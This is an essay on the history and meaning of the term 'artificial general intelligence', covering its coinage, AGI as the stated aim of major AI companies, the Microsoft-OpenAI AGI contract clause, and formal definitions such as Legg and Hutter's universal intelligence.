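Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who was looking for a term of his own in the early 2000s, remembered the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil using "strong AI" for something close to what people now call AGI, and contrasting it with "narrow AI". Wang lists Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) among several books that were less technical than the research literature but more influential.

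The change of meaning is easy to understand, because anyone who hears "strong AI" without having read Searle will probably assume that "strong" describes the machine. Used that way, the phrase names a kind of machine that engineers may or may not be able to build, rather than a thesis that is true or false.

Even people who know the older sense of "strong AI" sometimes misstate it. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, described it as Searle's hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. But Searle was attacking the thesis, which concerned programs more than behaviour. Goertzel may have been thinking of a later formulation by Searle, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Chinese room*, in which a suitably programmed computer "with the right inputs and outputs" would have a mind in the same sense that people do. Nine years after that post,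 Goertzel instead defined strong AI as the hypothesis that digital computers could have true consciousness. Searle's 1980 paper is mostly about understanding, and mentions consciousness only in passing.

Readers who confuse the two senses of "strong AI" can draw bad inferences. Even if Searle refuted strong AI in his sense, machines might still come to do most human jobs, and a company that is close to strong AI in the other sense may not be close to making products that have feelings. Explainers such as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* still have to distinguish AGI, strong AI and superintelligence. The newer term has not ended the confusion, since some people now use "AGI" to mean consciousness, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas complained.

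### Gubrud's warning

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He wanted to warn readers about a new kind of arms race and was not proposing a goal for AI research.

Most of the paper is about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost any product, including more assemblers. Gubrud argued that they would make a military balance between equals unstable. A stock of assemblers doubles each generation, so a country that starts one generation late has about half its rival's forces. He thought that a generation might take as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour late would have a sixteenth of its rival's forces. Each side would therefore feel pressure to start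 building first, and later to strike first.

He brought in AI because he expected it to cause the same trouble even if assemblers proved unworkable. He wrote that people had limited the pace of weapons production during the Cold War. People get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes refuse to fight. Machines that replaced them throughout industry and the armed forces would remove those limits. A fully automated production system could also copy itself, though more slowly than assemblers could.

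Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any part of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems need not resemble the brain, be "conscious" or have any ability that their work doesn't require.

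This definition depends only on whether a machine can replace people at work, and leaves out the question that interested Searle. In that respect it resembles Simon's forecast of 1965 and OpenAI's later charter. Gubrud also doubted that AI would stay at the human level for long, if it ever stopped there. Even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would have advantages over people, because it would never tire and its owners could make copies that didn't need twenty years of schooling. He called for arms control with intrusive inspection, a treaty against weapons in space and, eventually, a shared system of international security.

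Gubrud also used the phrase in the abstract of his conference poster, but he didn't present it as a new term, and elsewhere in the paper he wrote simply of "advanced artificial intelligence". The phrase did not catch on. Goertzel lived nearby and worked on the subject, but he learned of the paper only some years after he had started using the same words.

### A title for a book

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on how to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI". Goertzel worried that it was too controversial, since it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He was also doing narrow work himself, such as applying machine learning to genetic data, and he thought this was real AI too. He emailed friends for better ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him at a company called Webmind,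 suggested "artificial general intelligence". According to his 2011 account, Goertzel didn't love the phrase but soon decided it was better than the alternatives.

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who contributed to the book, said in a 2024 interview for an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg had tried out different ideas and chosen the title together. A blog post, *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), summarises a similar account that Voss published in 2017. In that account, he and a few others came to believe soon after 2000 that the hardware and the science were ready for a return to AI's original goal, and they found only about a dozen people working toward it.

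By 2020, Goertzel was less certain who had suggested the term. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel*, he said that it came from "either Shane Legg or Peter Voss" in a private email discussion, and that both may believe they invented it. The group had also considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". Pei Wang, another former employee of Goertzel's, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others disliked how the abbreviation would sound in English.

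The two accounts are compatible if Legg suggested the term and several people then agreed to it. Legg has the better claim to having proposed it, because Goertzel credited him in 2011, when the events were more recent, and gave up any claim of his own by doing so. TIME also credited Legg in 2023, reporting that he came up with the term independently in 2002, after Gubrud had first used it. The emails could settle the matter, but they were private.

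Sources also disagree about when the book *Artificial General Intelligence* came out. Goertzel says 2005 and Wang says 2006, while IBM and the 2019 blog post give 2007, the date in library records. The date matters mainly to anyone dating the term by the book, since Goertzel was already using the term more widely before the book came out.

In the book, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that their kind of research had never had a name, so they would "christen it" AGI. They used the label more narrowly than later users did, distinguishing AGI work from ordinary AI research because it was "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". This excluded a researcher who hoped for general intelligence one day but currently worked on speech recognition. The editors also had a commercial interest. Springer, the publisher, described Goertzel as the chief executive of two software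 firms and the leader of a team developing and commercialising AGI technology. The book included a chapter on the team's system, the Novamente AI Engine.

### Why not "strong AI"?

Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to Kurzweil's term "strong AI". First, the opposite of strong is weak, and they thought it needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when one of them, Deep Blue, played very strong chess. Kurzweil avoided the insult by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but those words are not opposites. Second, philosophers already used the term in Searle's sense.

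The new term appealed to them because it contained "AI", which everyone recognised, and because it recalled the *g* factor, or general intelligence, from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical measure of what the results have in common.

The comparison with *g* is loose, however. Psychologists calculate *g* from differences between people, and a high score means that someone does better than others across a set of tests. It does not measure how many kinds of task a person can do, because nearly everyone can attempt all of them. The term "artificial general intelligence" borrows from this research to describe breadth, which varies far more among machines than among people.

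Goertzel had doubts about all three words in the term. "Artificial" suggests an artifice or tool, but he wanted to build agents with purposes of their own. He also disliked the contrast between artificial and natural, since people and machines are both parts of nature. He said in 2020 that he much preferred "synthetic intelligence", a phrase Joscha Bach uses.

The term "general" is an overstatement, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Goertzel cited the work of Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, who described mathematically a truly general intelligence that would need infinite computing power. Goertzel treated generality as a matter of degree, and in a 2010 conference paper he gave it a formal definition, separate from his definition of intelligence.

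The word "intelligence" is poorly defined, and Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of it. Goertzel still kept the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thought people with a technical background grasped it at once, which mattered more to him than precision. Keeping it helped the term spread, but also let anyone who adopted it later define it their own way.

### A separate field

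Goertzel was living in the Washington area and consulting for government agencies when he began to gather people interested in AGI. In 2006 he organised a workshop at a Marriott hotel in Bethesda, Maryland. Wang estimates that around 40 researchers attended, while Goertzel estimates about 60. The group began holding annual conferences in 2008, started a journal in 2009, and also set up a society.

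According to Wang, the participants did not agree on a definition of AGI or on how to build it, but they did agree that intelligence is a whole with many sides and that researchers should study it as one. They needed their own name because narrow work was now called "AI", so people could no longer tell from "I work on AI" that a researcher was aiming for a general system. They held separate meetings because the mainstream did not widely accept their approach. Wang still uses "AI" in its original sense when he sets out his own position.

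Some of the research was older than the name. Wang's list of AGI projects includes Cyc, an attempt to write down millions of common-sense facts, and ACT-R, a model of human cognition based on psychological experiments. Wang also lists John Laird's 2012 book on Soar, the system to which Newell devoted his last decade, among works by participants in the field. The new term therefore covered established academic research as well as the ideas of outsiders and entrepreneurs.

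In the introduction to the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections, which give some idea of how their work had been received. Some critics thought AGI impossible, or denied that general intelligence exists. Others thought that special-purpose systems would always work better, that existing AI research already covered the subject, or that it was too early to start. Critics also said that AGI was hype, that research on it had produced nothing, and that it was dangerous. Few people could have held all eight views, since AGI can't be both impossible and dangerous, so the critics evidently had different reasons for staying away from the field. But Wang and Goertzel were advocates of AGI, and they may have chosen objections they felt able to answer.

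Some critics thought the whole idea incoherent. Wang and Goertzel replied that they meant a machine with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one that could solve every problem.

### Ridicule or neglect?

The pioneers remember hostility to the idea. Goertzel told Musser in 2026 that in the 1990s people "thought you were a nutcase" if you even mentioned machines that really think. In the 2020 interview he recalled that mentioning AGI or human-level AI in a university seminar was very daring. He said researchers had to talk about something practical, and could discuss AGI only in the bar afterwards, along with time travel. The 2006 workshop, held at a Marriott, had for him the feel of "starry eyed mavericks huddled in a basement".

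He recalled this many years later, after his cause had become famous, which gave him a reason to remember the opposition as fierce. In the book, he and Pennachin wrote more mildly that AGI research had kept "a very low profile" among scientists and intellectuals, which suggests that most people had not heard of it.

Respected mainstream figures were also asking for general systems at the time. McCarthy, Minsky and Nils Nilsson had all called for a return to human-level AI without losing their standing. Ronald Brachman, as president of AAAI, gave an address titled *(AA)AI: More than the Sum of Its Parts*, which Wang cites as a case for building separate abilities and then connecting them. Wang's remark that such calls made the subject less taboo, though still far from popular, partly supports Goertzel. So does the title of Nilsson's 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*,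 which plays on the reaction he expected from colleagues.

In *Stronger*, a master's thesis in science writing at MIT, Craft (2012) gave a sympathetic outsider's view of the small community working on general intelligence. Craft contrasted this community with the makers of Siri and of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, describing such products as "far more artificial than they are intelligent" and writing that none came near the all-purpose intelligence of a child. Craft adopted the community's own division between narrow and general AI, so the thesis is better evidence that the community could persuade a careful listener than of what other researchers thought.

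Goertzel's account of his own career also complicates the story of persecution. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people greatly exaggerate the "AI winters", the periods when American military funding fell, because research continued steadily in other countries. He cited, for example, John Andreae of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, who built a program that was supposed to learn everything from experience and reward. Andreae supervised John Cleary, who later worked with both Goertzel and Legg. Goertzel recalled that researchers like Andreae were isolated but had university posts and students.

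Most of this evidence points to neglect, with some mockery in private. Neglect could damage a career just as much, since young researchers need grants, publications and jobs, and the main conferences rewarded measurable progress on particular tasks. As late as 2020, the interviewer, Lex Fridman, himself an AI researcher, said the main machine-learning conferences still treated AGI as an outcast, even though OpenAI and DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, were openly pursuing it.

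By then the term had spread well beyond the people who chose it. The AGI conferences had grown to several hundred participants, but Goertzel described them as a gathering place for people who doubted that large neural networks were the best route to AGI, while the companies that had made the term famous were relying on those networks. Wang complains that many people now treat "AGI" and "large language model" as synonyms. When executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the group's AGI Society, pointed out that neither had defined the term.

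## How did AGI become the declared aim of the leading AI companies?

Shane Legg, who suggested the title of Goertzel's book, was one of the first people to put AGI in a business plan. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. Legg later recalled that they told investors on the front page of the plan that the company would build the world's first AGI. Hassabis liked to say that DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014 and kept the aim. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's current description of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

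### OpenAI before its charter

OpenAI's founders adopted the aim partly because they feared that DeepMind would achieve it first. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk a plan for a laboratory that would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Musk replied, "Agree on all." The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises it. In November 2015 Musk suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wanted the laboratory to focus on "strong AI distributed widely to humanity", using "strong AI" in its later sense of a capable machine.

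The founders were vaguer in public. At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a profit. It mentioned "human-level AI" and systems that might one day match people on virtually every intellectual task, but it did not use the term AGI. Musk used the term four months later, when he asked the head of the chipmaker Nvidia to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer.

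OpenAI's 2015 wording became important once its promises were disputed in court. In an April 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) asserted that since its founding it had had "one mission", to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The Verge quotes nearly the same sentence from articles of incorporation filed in December 2015, but it is probably quoting a later restatement. The original articles, as Musk's lawyers quoted them, mention only "technology related to artificial intelligence". Even in April 2018, OpenAI's strategy director testified to a congressional subcommittee that the goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity (Clark 2018). The emails support OpenAI's claim that its founders wanted general AI from the beginning, though the founders had not yet settled on the official wording.

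### The charter and its definition

OpenAI's charter, published on April 9, 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a machine has to work largely without supervision and do better than people, not just equal them, at most of the work that people pay for. The charter does not explain how to measure this.

OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details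 to case-by-case agreements, which would have given it a large say in whether any rival qualified.

Reporters noticed the change since OpenAI's launch. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI", a goal that people in machine learning regarded as either the Holy Grail or Pandora's box.

OpenAI has not always kept to its own definition. In July 2019 it described AGI as a system that would master each field as well as a world expert and master more fields than any one person, and compared it to a tool with the combined talents of Curie, Turing and Bach (OpenAI, 2019). This is a far higher standard, since a machine could outperform people at most paid jobs without matching Curie's talent. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and drops both autonomy and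 paid work from the definition.

OpenAI's tax returns were slower to change. An American non-profit has to describe its mission each year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether it deserves its tax exemption. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) still gave the mission as building "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that "safely benefits humanity", free of any pressure to earn a financial return. Its *Form 990 (2024)* (2025) uses the charter's wording instead.

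Fortune (2026) reported concern that the new description omits the word "safely", after OpenAI had restructured and taken on investors with a direct share in its profits. The charter's mission sentence never contained the word, so the omission is weaker evidence that OpenAI's aims changed than it may seem. However, the charter's next sentence promised "safe and beneficial AGI", and OpenAI left that out of its tax return. It also dropped the line about financial return, which fits the restructuring better than it fits a simple edit of the wording.

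### Meta and the Chinese companies

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had run a respected AI laboratory for a decade before it named general intelligence as a goal. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, release it openly where that was responsible, and make it widely available. He told The Verge that Meta had concluded it needed general intelligence to build the products it wanted, and admitted that he had no short definition of the term.

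In China, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and told the Chinese business press that its goal was AGI. In its slogan, the company talks of unravelling "the mystery of AGI with curiosity". Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, in 2019. Zhipu has also presented AGI as its mission, including to the investors who bought its shares when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The aim has spread to manufacturers as well. In March 2026 Musk predicted that his car company, Tesla, would build AGI too, and would probably be the first to build it in humanoid form.

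The leading AI companies disagree about whether to publish their models, whether to sell products and how much to fear AGI. DeepMind's founders came from the small group that used the term AGI before it was respectable, but Zuckerberg adopted it fourteen years after DeepMind was founded, when ChatGPT had already made general-purpose systems commercially necessary.

### Recruiting

The clearest evidence of the aim's purpose comes from OpenAI's recruiting. While drafting the company's launch announcement with Altman, Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, he conceded that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, "but we believe the goal and the structure are right". The published version left out the pay and added a hope that the goal and structure were what mattered most "to the best in the field". In *The OpenAI Mission* (March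 2019), co-founders Brockman and Sutskever presented AGI as the whole field's founding vision and ended their case for it with "we're hiring!"

Other companies' leaders have reasoned the same way. Zuckerberg told The Verge in 2024 that "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems". Liang likewise thought that recruits came to DeepSeek mainly to work on the hardest problems.

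This evidence shows what employers believed would attract researchers, but it is weaker evidence of what actually attracted them. OpenAI grew from 52 employees on its 2016 tax return to 99 the following year, but it offered the freedom to publish as well as the goal of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, privately defended that freedom in 2016 as useful "for recruitment purposes". Some of OpenAI's best people still left. In June 2017 Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding researchers, to work on Tesla's computer vision, a narrower problem than AGI. By 2025 the goal no longer distinguished the large laboratories from one another, and money mattered more. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

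### Raising money

Pursuing AGI led OpenAI to seek far more money than a research charity can usually raise. At its launch, OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Its revenue, mostly from donations, was about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for the computing power to build AGI. In 2019 it created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment but capped investors' returns. Brockman and Sutskever said its purpose was to raise more capital for building AGI.

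The aim also appeared in a draft term sheet from August 2018, which advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because it was difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read it and thought it described a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

The largest investor seems to have sided with Birchall. GeekWire went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, many of them internal Microsoft emails. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, reported that on a visit to OpenAI he had been unable "to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". When Microsoft did invest $1 billion in July 2019, its executives had other reasons:

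- Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models.
- Satya Nadella, the chief executive, testified that he and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches.
- Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the real money to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

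Musk's side selected these documents to support his case, so they are a partial record. But they come from several executives over more than a year, and none of the executives argues in them for investing because AGI was near. Microsoft was paying for better language models and a large customer, while OpenAI needed the aim of AGI to explain to its donors and staff why a charity was taking the money.

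Safe Superintelligence, a company with nothing to sell, is better evidence that the aim can raise money. Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and it promised to make no product before superintelligence. Investors put in $1 billion that year and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever's reputation must account for much of this, but investors were still backing him to build superintelligence and nothing else. DeepSeek, by contrast, started with money from Liang's own hedge fund. He said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise money and that his problem was getting chips.

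### Choosing research

In its early years OpenAI turned down other work because its aim was AGI. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, proposed a collaboration on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans" and sensed little interest. OpenAI was then training a system to beat champions at the video game Dota 2, which Horvitz suspected was meant to show why people should worry about AI. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to pay for its computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It chose to license its technology to Microsoft instead.

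The refusal lasted less than a year. In June 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, an interface that let other companies pay to use its language models. Mira Murati, who was in charge of applied AI, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft wanted to see that revenue before it invested again. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and a paid version the following February. By April 2026 it was concentrating on business customers and programming, and dropping what it regarded as side projects, such as its video generator Sora.

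It is hard to tell which of the companies' choices after 2022 came from the aim of building AGI, because a company that wanted to sell a popular chatbot would also have built larger language models. DeepMind's record is also mixed, since its own grid classes its most celebrated systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, as narrow. DeepMind treated games as practice for general methods, much as Newell had treated puzzles, but the methods it used to win at Go did not produce a machine that could do anything else.

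### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made AGI a legal term. In July 2019 OpenAI announced only that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract stayed secret until the Musk trial. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in the words of OpenAI's charter, changed only from plural to singular.

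Under the original terms, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and its board held that power, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Once the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology. These terms followed from OpenAI's mission, because if AGI was for all of humanity, a single investor should not own it, and a board with a duty to humanity should be able to prevent that.

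The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about agreeing to the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Once the technology improved, the clause became a serious risk to Microsoft, and the definition made it hard to tell when the clause would apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone could test if a system outperformed humans at most valuable work before employers had widely adopted it. If law or caution slowed adoption, a machine might meet the definition without any proof that it did.

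In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete test, which The Information revealed in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion (The Information, quoted in Simon Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to generate these profits.

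The reported test was whether OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profit, though many people took it to mean that OpenAI had to earn that much first. Someone would have had to judge this ability from a forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Wired reported in 2025 that the board could still declare AGI by the charter's definition, but that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have passed the profit test. The $100 billion figure came from the cap on returns. Microsoft would have to give up its rights only when the technology could pay off the early investors in full, so the clause, originally meant to protect the public, now also protected those investors.

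Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold of this kind may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. Microsoft had this incentive because its rights lasted until AGI was declared. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the two renegotiated. OpenAI (2025) set out the new terms. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI did not say who would sit on the panel or what evidence they would use. Much less now depended on the answer:

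- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, though its rights would no longer be exclusive once AGI arrived.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

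A finding by the panel could therefore have saved OpenAI a lot of money, but it could no longer have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. The panel would still make that decision, with the same consequences. The statement did not include the definition, which the public had still not seen.

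Two months later the companies dropped the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27 without mentioning AGI. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion. The contract no longer depends on anyone deciding whether AGI exists, so Microsoft's rights did not change when OpenAI's leaders suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived.

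Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, reads the change as a trade between OpenAI, which wanted to sell its models through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft, which wanted to be rid of the clause. He could not tell whether the companies had concluded that AGI would not arrive by 2032 or that it no longer mattered to their business. They had tried for seven years to attach consequences to the term, and in the end they preferred dates and sums of money, which could be checked.

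### The charter and the principles of 2026

On April 26, the day before the clause ended, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of how OpenAI means to pursue its mission. The mission sentence is unchanged, and OpenAI (2026) repeated it in a policy agenda that June, but most of the text around it differs from the charter's. AGI appears twelve times in the charter but only twice in the principles, which don't define it. Superintelligence appears once in the principles, in a warning that a handful of companies might control it.

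| | Charter (2018) | Principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | Broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership, cooperative orientation | Democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience, adaptability |
| Main danger | A late race to AGI without time for precautions | A few companies holding power over superintelligence |
| Rival projects | Stop competing and assist one that is close to AGI and careful about safety | Expect to work with other AGI efforts at times, before going further |
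| Products | Not mentioned | Needed so that users can do more |
| Changes of course | Commitments meant to guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will explain when and why its principles change |

The most important difference is that Altman left out the promise to assist a rival. In the charter, OpenAI set a condition and stated what it would do when that condition was met. Altman wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could turn out to mean more than the old pledge, since it allows for a pause that involves everyone, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any specific action. The charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the pledge.

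The charter also treats AGI as something that will arrive at a particular moment, perhaps in another laboratory, and that OpenAI has to prepare for. Altman's principles describe a technology that is already spreading and improving step by step, with society adjusting to each new level. Altman defends buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a means to universal prosperity. In 2019 OpenAI had called building products a change of focus, but it now intends to empower people by building them.

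### Other words for the aim

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has never made AGI its official aim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2024 essay that he found the term imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Ben Mann, another founder, prefers "transformative AI", according to Fletcher and Khan, and would judge whether a system qualifies by whether employers would hire it. Anthropic's ambition is still similar to building AGI, because the system Amodei describes would satisfy most definitions of AGI and exceed several of them.

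Other companies now aim for superintelligence rather than AGI. Safe Superintelligence has had that goal since its founding, when it announced "one goal and one product". Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Zuckerberg, eighteen months after committing Meta to general intelligence, reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". He described an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals, much more modest than the machine I. J. Good had in mind.

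Microsoft was the last of these companies to change, because its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from doing so earlier. Within weeks of the October 2025 agreement, Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and now ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, announced a superintelligence team. He described its aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and work on particular human problems, such as medical diagnosis. He treated AGI, the point at which a machine matches people at all tasks, as a stage on the way to superintelligence. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Microsoft had its own frontier models and was free to compete directly with OpenAI.

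## What would count as AGI?

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their contractual test for AGI after seven years. Researchers have proposed many other tests, most of which measure one of four things: a machine's success across all possible environments, its ability to learn, the share of human work it can do, or how its mental abilities compare with a person's. Tests that measure the same thing can still give different results, because most also require a choice of whom to compare the machine with and how well it must do to pass.

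### Success across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person it was. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

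- π is the agent, which could be a program or even a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
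- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its weighted rewards.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

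This weighting can rank a specialist above a generalist. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that gets a reward of 0.4 in all three scores 0.4 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.35. If the specialist instead succeeded only in the most complex environment, it would score 0.125, less than the generalist.

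The formula therefore measures breadth only indirectly. Legg and Hutter pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue would have very low universal intelligence, as most people would want. But its score would be low partly because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has a small weight. An equally narrow system for playing a much simpler game would score higher.

The toy case exaggerates the problem, since no single environment has to have half the weight when there are infinitely many. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score still depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less (about a dozen characters of text), even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

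The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". They knew this, but expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice can make an enormous difference. They described an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, but never gives a reward again once the agent departs from it. On some reference machines this environment has a very short program, and therefore an overwhelming weight. Depending on the machine chosen, any policy that a computer could follow can score close to the top, and AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, can score close to the bottom. Such reference machines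 are contrived, but nobody has found an accepted way to rule them out.

Legg and Hutter's definition includes no comparison with humans and no threshold. They suspected that people might not score especially well, because the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. The formula gives a precise meaning to "more intelligent", but a company could not use it to find out whether it had built AGI.

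### Learning from limited experience

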